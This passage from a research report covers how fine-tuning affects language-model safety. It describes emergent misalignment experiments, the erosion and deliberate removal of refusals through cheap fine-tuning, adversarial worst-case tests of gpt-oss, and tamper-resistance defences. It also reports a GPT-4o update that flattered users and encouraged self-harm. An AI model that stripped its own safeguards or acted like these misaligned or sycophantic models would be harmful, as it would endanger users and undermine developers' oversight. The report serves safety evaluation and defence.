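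A second university study suggests that persistence depends on the data. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds of DPO with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, the safety margin fell by 24 per cent after helpfulness training, while the helpfulness margin fell by 69 per cent after safety training, the same lopsided pattern that Plaut found. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety pairs give a much stronger signal, the safety margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 during helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the models write their own, so their results are weaker evidence about behaviour than Plaut's.

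One run of Plaut's experiment, including evaluation, took only about 20 GPU-hours, but the full experiment had 480 combinations of four models, two ranks, two judges, two values of β, three seeds and five training sequences. That comes to about 400 GPU-days, which would have taken 13 months on one card.

### Models with a deliberate fault

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples made it misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by expressing a willingness to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. It is convenient to study because researchers can produce it on demand and then try to repair it.

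Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used LoRA to produce this fault in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). Each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre GPU. They made 12 faulty versions of a model, each trained on one topic and one kind of task, such as tutoring or summarising, and tested each on all the topics and tasks. The fault spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic, so a safety test that varies only the topic can miss much of the variation.

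Training a faulty model on good answers also brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers came from a different task than the one that had caused the misalignment. Trying all 12 sets of good answers on all 12 faulty models takes 144 training runs of 20 to 75 minutes each, which one GPU could finish in two to eight days.

Askin and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The students became misaligned even when they trained only on text they had written themselves and a faulty teacher supplied only the probability of each token. Filtering the text for bad content wouldn't prevent this, because the teacher influences the student through those probabilities.

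These experiments worked on small models, but others haven't. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the original experiment on 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, using rank-32 adapters and two seeds. They compared each model with a control trained on good examples of the same task. Only two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and both were very large (DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B). Three more, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, showed it with one seed, and the other seven didn't show it.

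The choice of bad examples explains much of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to examples closer in subject to their test questions, all 12 models became misaligned, although some of that was the models repeating what they had been taught. Larger models were still affected more. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe 2025 experiments by Chua and colleagues that used similar training. The misalignment rate there was about 42 per cent for Qwen3-32B and between 0 and 9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

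Model size may matter less among models that fit on one GPU. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and reports nearly the same susceptibility score for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (0.217) as for the 12-billion-parameter one (0.220). Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B, at 0.197 against 0.236. Training also made every model less coherent, especially Qwen3-8B. A model can get a bad alignment score just because it writes poor answers, so Askin and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it also made sense.

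Open weights let Schreiber and Goldstein save checkpoints every few steps, and they found that models usually learned the training task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90 per cent of the task skill and no statistically significant misalignment. "No significant misalignment" is a weak standard, though, because a test of 720 answers can miss a small effect. They couldn't repeat the analysis with GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints.

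### Who has the hardware

Surveys of academic computing show how many people could use single-card methods, but not how many gained something from them.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) describes access to GPUs among natural language processing (NLP) researchers at about the time QLoRA appeared. In the survey, 87.8 per cent of respondents shared 9.7 per cent of the GPUs, while 15 people had access to 85.6 per cent of them. Lack of hardware had prevented 57.4 per cent of respondents from running some experiments.

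Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, most often data-centre cards. Some waited two or three days for their turn. At one American liberal arts college, the whole supply was four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. Between 70 and 80 per cent used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning and running models, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited this small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may not represent academia well. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, nonetheless use two of its figures, the four GPUs and the 85 per cent, as their evidence on academic hardware.

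The evidence from published papers is similar. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024. They also asked 229 first authors how many GPUs they had used. For the 140 papers that allowed a comparison, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 per cent had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper. A paper that reports one GPU may therefore have needed several to find its settings.

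Single-card methods do not appear to have shifted NLP research towards small machines. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences. Among those that gave a GPU count, the share with one or two GPUs fell from 49.5 per cent in 2020 to 35.9 per cent in 2025. The median computing capability in 2025 was 1,248 teraflops, equal to four A100s.

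That fall is hard to interpret because reporting changed so much. About 15 per cent of papers gave both the model and number of GPUs in 2020, compared with 49 per cent in 2025. As a share of all papers, those reporting one or two GPUs rose from roughly 7 to 18 per cent. We can't tell from either trend whether LoRA made a project possible, since a group with four cards may also use it to run four experiments at once instead of spreading one model across all four.

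The United States has shared national computers for people without enough hardware of their own. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But use of the national systems is uneven. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71 per cent of users and took about three quarters of the computing time. They point out that applying for resources takes staff and free time, which smaller universities often lack. A lecturer with their own GPU doesn't have to apply, which may be its biggest advantage for someone with a heavy teaching load.

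### Downloads and hosted training

Hugging Face reports 3 million TRL downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many people use the library. An automated test can install it many times a day, and a user who rents a fresh machine for each run installs it each time. The count also doesn't separate companies from universities. Adding up downloads for different libraries would count some users twice, because Unsloth runs on top of TRL. A steep rise over several years would suggest growing interest, but it wouldn't show how many users do research or had no other way to do it.

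Researchers can also use Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines Lab. The user's training script runs on an ordinary computer and sends data and instructions to the company's GPUs, which do the heavy computation. Tinker trains only adapters, with a default rank of 32 according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*. It avoids the memory limit of a small card but can't run the full-parameter check that Plaut was missing. For the 85 per cent in Khandelwal's survey with no cloud budget, a card the university already owns may be the only free option.

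### From small adapters to large models

The best argument that modest hardware is enough is that most highly cited papers come from outside the best-equipped fifth. In the data that Chen and colleagues collected for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability had at least 83.9 per cent of the total capability each year but at most 32 per cent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank.

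Citations can't settle the matter, though, because the data omit experiments that nobody could run, including most work on the largest models. With 16-bit LoRA, one card holds a model of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. Even in 4 bits, the weights alone of a leading open-weight model with a trillion parameters take up about 500 GB, more than six 80 GB cards can hold. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, already put the typical need for fine-tuning or running an existing model at four to eight H100s.

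Studies that use only small models can miss emergent misalignment. With the original kind of training example, someone testing only the models below 30 billion parameters in Schreiber and Goldstein's set would have found no emergent misalignment and might have concluded that open-weight models were immune. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. If that holds generally, experiments on small models with light safety training will underestimate the damage to carefully trained ones. However, they warn that this pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

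It is also unclear whether results from adapters apply to full-parameter training. The two methods can score equally on the training task but differ in what the model forgets. What the model forgets is often the main question in alignment research, since it may lose safety behaviour.

Sometimes researchers can measure a problem in large models but test a remedy only in a small one. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading instruction to the answer options of multiple-choice questions and tested 12 models. When the instruction contained a threat, 39 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers became wrong, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Liou and colleagues then tried to reduce this weakness with DPO and PPO, which they found more promising than changing the prompt, but they fine-tuned only Qwen3-8B. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so outsiders can't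 use these tools to test the same remedy on Gemini, where the problem was worse.

Questions about pre-training are mostly out of reach too. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating the pre-training of Pythia-1B, a small research model, would take 72 days on one A100 and 370 days on one RTX 3090. The 6.9-billion-parameter version wouldn't run on any single card they tested. Askin and colleagues partly got round this by pre-training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on an artificial language, which let them control everything it had seen. The fault again followed the task more than the topic. However, the artificial language has no harmful meanings, so the experiment can show how a learned behaviour spreads but not why a chatbot might start making threats.

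### Few seeds, or many

When an experiment uses few random seeds, its main result can depend on which seeds were used. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in two of 12 open-weight models with their first seed and in five with their second. A group with only enough compute for one seed might have reported 17 per cent or 42 per cent, and could not have known from its own results that the other figure was possible.

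With three seeds, Plaut estimated average safety persistence fairly precisely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.79 to 0.90 at β = 0.05. Estimates for individual models could be much less precise. At β = 0.1, the interval for Qwen was 0.81 to 1.38, so Qwen may have lost about a fifth of its safety gain or become even safer.

Supporters of small-scale work can reply that short runs remedy this. A student could repeat one of the 75-minute Carnegie Mellon training runs with ten different seeds overnight, in 12.5 hours. A group that uses its whole compute budget on one run of a huge model can't do that. Short runs also make claims easier for others to check, especially when researchers publish their code and data, as Plaut did with the code.

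The reply is strong for short training runs on chat models but weaker for agents, whose long transcripts slow both training and testing. Ten seeds of one of Plaut's configurations would take more than eight days on one card, and a comparison needs at least two configurations. Researchers with little hardware would often do better to test fewer settings with more seeds. The two ranks gave roughly the same results, so dropping one would have allowed six seeds instead of three with the same total compute.

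Checking whether an apparent difference is real sometimes takes more test answers rather than more training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares training schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and finds that the largest gap between their scores shrank steadily as the number of sampled answers grew. Generating extra answers from a finished model needs much less memory than training it, so even a group with one small GPU can usually do it.

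Running more seeds makes a result about a small adapter more certain, but testing whether it holds for a larger model or for full-parameter training takes at least one run on bigger hardware. ACCESS, the US programme that allocates time on shared academic computers, has a quick approval route for small requests, though its current funding is due to end in 2027. A good use of such a request would be to repeat Plaut's main comparison with full-parameter training on one 7-billion-parameter model, because the code and the adapter results for comparison already exist.

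## Checking that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model to summarise meetings or solve mathematics problems can also change what it refuses, even though the person training it usually doesn't want that. This became widely known in 2023, when researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one epoch, the model gave harmful answers to 31.8 per cent of their test prompts, according to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The original model's figure was 1.8 per cent in a different test in the same paper.

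In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used 4-bit LoRA to investigate why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset, then repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers weakened safety much less. Quantization and LoRA were the same in both cases, so the main cause seems to be unfamiliar content or style in the answers rather than the mechanics of training. This conclusion is open to doubt because the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning, which have little safety training to lose.

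### Measurements on newer models

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on four harmless tasks, using the kind of set-up a single-card user would have (TRL, LoRA at rank 16 or 64, and one A100). They gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts before and after training. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, classified as harmful. The figures for the fine-tuned models come from the checkpoint with the best task accuracy.

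| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false questions | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC, multiple-choice science | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Most of the changes to the two 8-billion-parameter models are small, and some are improvements. The two large figures for ARC are misleading. Training on ARC taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often did the same when asked something dangerous. Llama Guard judged many of these replies unsafe, although a reply such as "C" contains no harmful information. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different problem from losing safety behaviour.

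Other recent studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA raised average harmful-answer rates from 1–5 per cent to 19–31 per cent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, the same model and data that produced a rise of under two points in the table. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data increased the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused from 82 to 95 per cent.

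The choice of test prompts explains some of this disagreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it ended up safer than the original on one of their four prompt sets and less safe on another. The length of training also matters, but unpredictably. In their runs, harm usually rose during the first two epochs and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it kept rising or stayed high. Users therefore can't look up how much a planned run will weaken a model's safety and have to measure it themselves.

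### Whether LoRA is safer than full-parameter training

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA preserved refusals less well than full fine-tuning, even though it changes the model less. They tested LLaVA, a family of models made by training the chat model Vicuna to answer questions about images, on about 500 harmful text-only requests. They then used Llama Guard to search the supposedly harmless training data, removed the 247 unsafe examples they found, and trained the models again. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

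| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna) | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Full-parameter, original data | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| LoRA, original data | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Full-parameter, filtered data | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, filtered data | 6.0 | 1.0 |

LoRA did worse at both sizes with the original data. The two methods were about equal with the filtered data, though both were still less safe than Vicuna. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picked up more from the hidden harmful examples because it learns more readily from a small number of examples. Each row reports only one model, and the gaps between the methods are only about two standard errors.

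Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reported a clear advantage for LoRA over full-parameter training when they used SFT to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The three models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained them to imitate R1. Full-parameter training ran for 5 epochs and LoRA for 10, usually at rank 1 and only on the MLP matrices. After every epoch they tested each model on 310 harmful requests and on mathematics, science and programming questions.

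Full-parameter training made the models safer but lowered their reasoning scores, a loss known as the safety tax. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model did slightly worse on programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved. Full-parameter training changed most of the 14B model's weight matrices in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, whereas a single direction was enough for LoRA.

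Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model. The damage to the old skill is at most proportional to

(adapter rank − rank the new task needs) / intrinsic dimension of the old skill,

where the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the old skill is spread across. If the rank is 4 higher than necessary and the old skill has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 3.4 per cent of the loss from having no skill at all. At an intrinsic dimension of 15.5 it is 26 per cent, and at 1.2 the bound guarantees nothing. Reasoning is plausibly spread across many directions and refusal across few, which would favour LoRA. The theory predicts a smaller advantage when the old skill is simpler, and the advantage did disappear when they taught refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. That is only one small model, though, so it is weak support for the theory.

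The two studies are compatible because they trained in opposite directions. Zong and colleagues taught a new task to models that already refused harmful requests, which put the refusals at risk. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models to refuse, which put their reasoning at risk. In both studies, LoRA easily picked up the refusal behaviour in the training data, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman intended and Zong and colleagues did not.

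The LLaVA result is more relevant to someone training on an ordinary task, and it supports filtering the data more than it supports avoiding LoRA. *SC-LoRA* (2025) also provides some evidence in LoRA's favour. After being trained to summarise conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 5.5 per cent of prompts with full-parameter training and 2.4 per cent with LoRA. These percentages fit a test of 330 prompts, which would mean 18 harmful answers against 8, so the difference could be due to chance. Variants of LoRA offer no obvious protection either, since *SaLoRA* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data with DoRA or PiSSA also weakened safety.

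### Safe LoRA, step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no safety data and no further training. It compares the adapter with the changes that the developer made when turning the base model into a chat model, and works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the chat model's. The result, V, stands for what instruction and safety training changed.
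2. Build a projection matrix from it, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying by Ĉ keeps the part of an update that lies in the directions V covers and discards the rest.
3. Multiply the adapter's update, BA, by Ĉ.
4. Measure the similarity between the update before and after, as the cosine of the angle between them. If it is below a chosen threshold, use the projected update. Otherwise leave the adapter alone.

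If the matrix has a single column and V is (3, 4), the update (2, 1) projects to (1.2, 1.6). The similarity between the two is 0.89, above the threshold of 0.35, so the original update is kept. The update (4, −2) projects to (0.48, 0.64), with a similarity of 0.18, so the projection replaces it and removes more than four fifths of its length. The corrected update is still low-rank, because ĈBA is the same adapter with B replaced by ĈB, so the user can save it as an ordinary adapter file.

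If V is square and invertible, the exact formula makes Ĉ the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It avoids the matrix inverse, so it takes 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds. But it isn't a true projection, because it gives more weight to directions in which V is large and also rescales the update. In the example, it would turn (4, −2) into (2.4, 3.2), which is five times as long as the exact result.

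The faster version of Safe LoRA worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA training on Alpaca, the model failed to refuse 86.7 per cent of harmful prompts, and Safe LoRA cut that to 6.7 per cent. The first figure overstates the danger because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase. GPT-4 gave the answers an average harm score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of them must have been fairly mild. When the model was trained to summarise conversations, correcting 7 of the 64 adapted matrices cut the share of unrefused harmful prompts from 9.7 to 3.9 per cent without reducing summary quality.

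Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained almost nothing from Safe LoRA. After training on the same harmless conversations, the model did not refuse 7.3 per cent of prompts. Safe LoRA reduced this only to 7.0 per cent, while the summary score fell from 49.0 to 47.6. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested the method independently. The table shows task accuracy and the percentage of harmful answers for each method's most accurate checkpoint.

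| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | Safe LoRA: accuracy | Safe LoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Safe LoRA helped on GSM8K but made both measures worse on science questions. One likely reason is that V contains everything the developer changed after pre-training, including style and general helpfulness, so it is only a rough guide to safety. The method also requires the developer to have published the base model. It is worth trying if a test has found a problem, but it is not a substitute for testing.

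### Safety examples and safety prompts

Another precaution is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, adding 250 such examples lowered the harmful-answer rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. The rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 per cent with 1,000, so extra examples soon stopped helping. Hsu and colleagues found hardly any benefit on Alpaca, but they appear to have added only about ten examples to a dataset of 50,000.

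More recent results depend on the model. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, used full-parameter training on mathematics and then tested the models with harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past refusals. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Model | Mathematics only | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.8 | 13.6 |
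| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 8.5 |

The safety examples helped the Llama models but hurt Qwen and Gemma, perhaps because the added refusals replaced better ones those two had already learned. If so, it would be safer to use refusals generated by the model itself, which would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding about familiar answers, but this is a guess. Too many refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zong and colleagues include ordinary examples when they train on safety data afterwards.

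An easier precaution involves the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. On Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this greatly reduced the loss of safety and sometimes eliminated it.

### The before-and-after test

A usable test compares the original chat model with the finished file on three sets of questions:

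- **Harmful requests**, to measure harmful compliance. SORRY-Bench has 440 across 44 categories, and StrongREJECT has 310.
- **Harmless requests that look dangerous**, to measure wrongful refusal. XSTest has 250, such as a question about how to shoot a photo.
- **Questions from the task itself**, held out from training, to measure whether the run achieved anything.

The second set matters because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) had this problem with models trained on refusals and could not resolve the comparison. The rate of wrongful refusals also helps explain a rise in harmful compliance. Vicuna 7B refused 26 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, while the fully trained LLaVA model made from it refused only about 9 per cent. The LLaVA model had become more likely to answer questions in general, both harmless and harmful.

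Both models need the same prompts, chat format, system prompt, sampling temperature and answer-length limit, and these should match the settings people will use. Temperature can change the result. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference.

Automatic judges make mistakes, so the user should read a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. Empty and nonsensical answers should be counted separately. If a model has learned to reply only with letters or "true" and "false", Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions in that format. Refusal tests are too narrow for an agent that uses tools, which needs tasks like Plaut's, where the safe response is often to ask the user a question.

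### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 4 of 200 prompts, or 2 per cent, and the fine-tuned model to 10, or 5 per cent. Treating the two results as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is

0.05 − 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.030 ± 0.036,

or from −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. The test can't tell whether the model has stayed the same or become several times as harmful.

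Because both models answered the same prompts, the user can get more from the data by comparing them prompt by prompt. Only the prompts on which the models differ carry information about the change. Let b be the number on which only the new model was harmful and c the number on which only the old one was. The interval is then

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

| | b | c | Rise, 95% interval | Exact p-value |
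|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model fails on the same 4 prompts and 6 others | 6 | 0 | 0.6 to 5.4 points | 0.03 |
| The models share only 1 failure | 9 | 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 points | 0.15 |

The totals are 4 and 10 in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that the model got worse. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each prompt whose result changed was equally likely to change in either direction. With counts this small, the p-value is more reliable than the interval.

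More prompts help in either case. If the true rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, a test that treats the results as independent needs about 590 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT together have 750. Unsloth reports 300 tokens a second for a 3-billion-parameter model on a T4, and at that speed generating 750 answers of 300 tokens takes about 12 minutes. Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces sampling noise but doesn't broaden the range of requests tested.

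A statistically insignificant rise in unsafe responses doesn't show that the model is safe, because a small test can miss a real rise. It is better to set the largest acceptable rise before training and pass the model only if the whole interval around the measured rise is below that limit. Alderete and colleagues took this approach when they compared LoRA with full-parameter training, using a margin of 2 points either way. With tuned learning rates, the difference was 0.37 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.75, so they could call the methods equivalent.

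If the rate of harmful answers may rise by at most 2 percentage points, 200 prompts are too few to show that a model passes, even if fine-tuning changes nothing. When both models have a rate of 2 per cent, the confidence interval for the difference extends to 2.7 points, treating their results as independent. With 440 prompts it extends to 1.9 points, which would just pass. A model that gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5 per cent.

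These intervals describe one trained file, which is what matters to someone about to use it, but they don't cover a second run. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, five runs that differed only in random seed gave harmful-answer rates from 73 to 82 per cent. A retrained model therefore needs testing again, even if the data and settings stay the same.

If the model fails, the user can filter the data, lower the learning rate, try another checkpoint, add safety examples or apply Safe LoRA. A user who tries several of these needs to run the final test on harmful prompts that were not used to choose between them.

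## Deciding on open-weight releases when fine-tuning is cheap

In 2023, researchers removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter chat model using one GPU and under $200. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and someone who wants to remove them can keep training until they are gone. Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and regulators judging that decision, therefore can't assume that the safety behaviour will last and have to consider what the model could do without it.

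The owner of a closed model can also filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report as saying that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model.

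Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train one. Casper and colleagues report that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one person has paid to train such a model and shared it, everyone else can download it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models usually test whether the released version refuses dangerous requests. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also tested whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also considers whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

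Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars for GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best in-house methods, they trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

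The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and lower than o3 on the other three internal tests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology version was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Any gain from training for cybersecurity was within the margin of error, and without hints the model completed none of the simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company released it.

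These tests are much better evidence of the risk than a refusal test, because few attackers have OpenAI's skills or software. But when one team fails to raise a capability, another might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools around the model, and no further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their tuned model with untuned rival open models, which understates what the rivals could do and so probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

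The reassurance doesn't extend to later models. A month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace. Developers of stronger models therefore have to repeat the test, but few seem to. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

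### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could worry less about fine-tuning if refusals were harder to remove. TAR, one of the best-known attempts to make them so, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive it. Papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

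In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had published defences built in. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran an automated search for the most damaging version of the attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

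They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack could appear to succeed even if it badly damaged the model. In one unrestricted search, for example, Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so its answers would have been of little use.

Even with the condition, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. In smaller tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 0.93, so larger models were no safer.

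TAR reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than any other published defence, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 per cent to about 18. Eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, which Hossain and colleagues applied themselves, left Llama models scoring 7 to 9 per cent, no better than guessing, since most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. Even so, these models' average score for harmful answers after tampering was at least 0.70.

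Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82 on any model. Such defences may therefore help against low-effort tampering, but a developer can't use them to justify releasing a dangerous model. The benchmark measures how models answer written requests, not whether the answers would help anyone cause harm in practice.

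### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. If the developer instead filters that knowledge out of the pre-training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pre-training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could be misused. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

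They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the standard test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but their general knowledge was intact.

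O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

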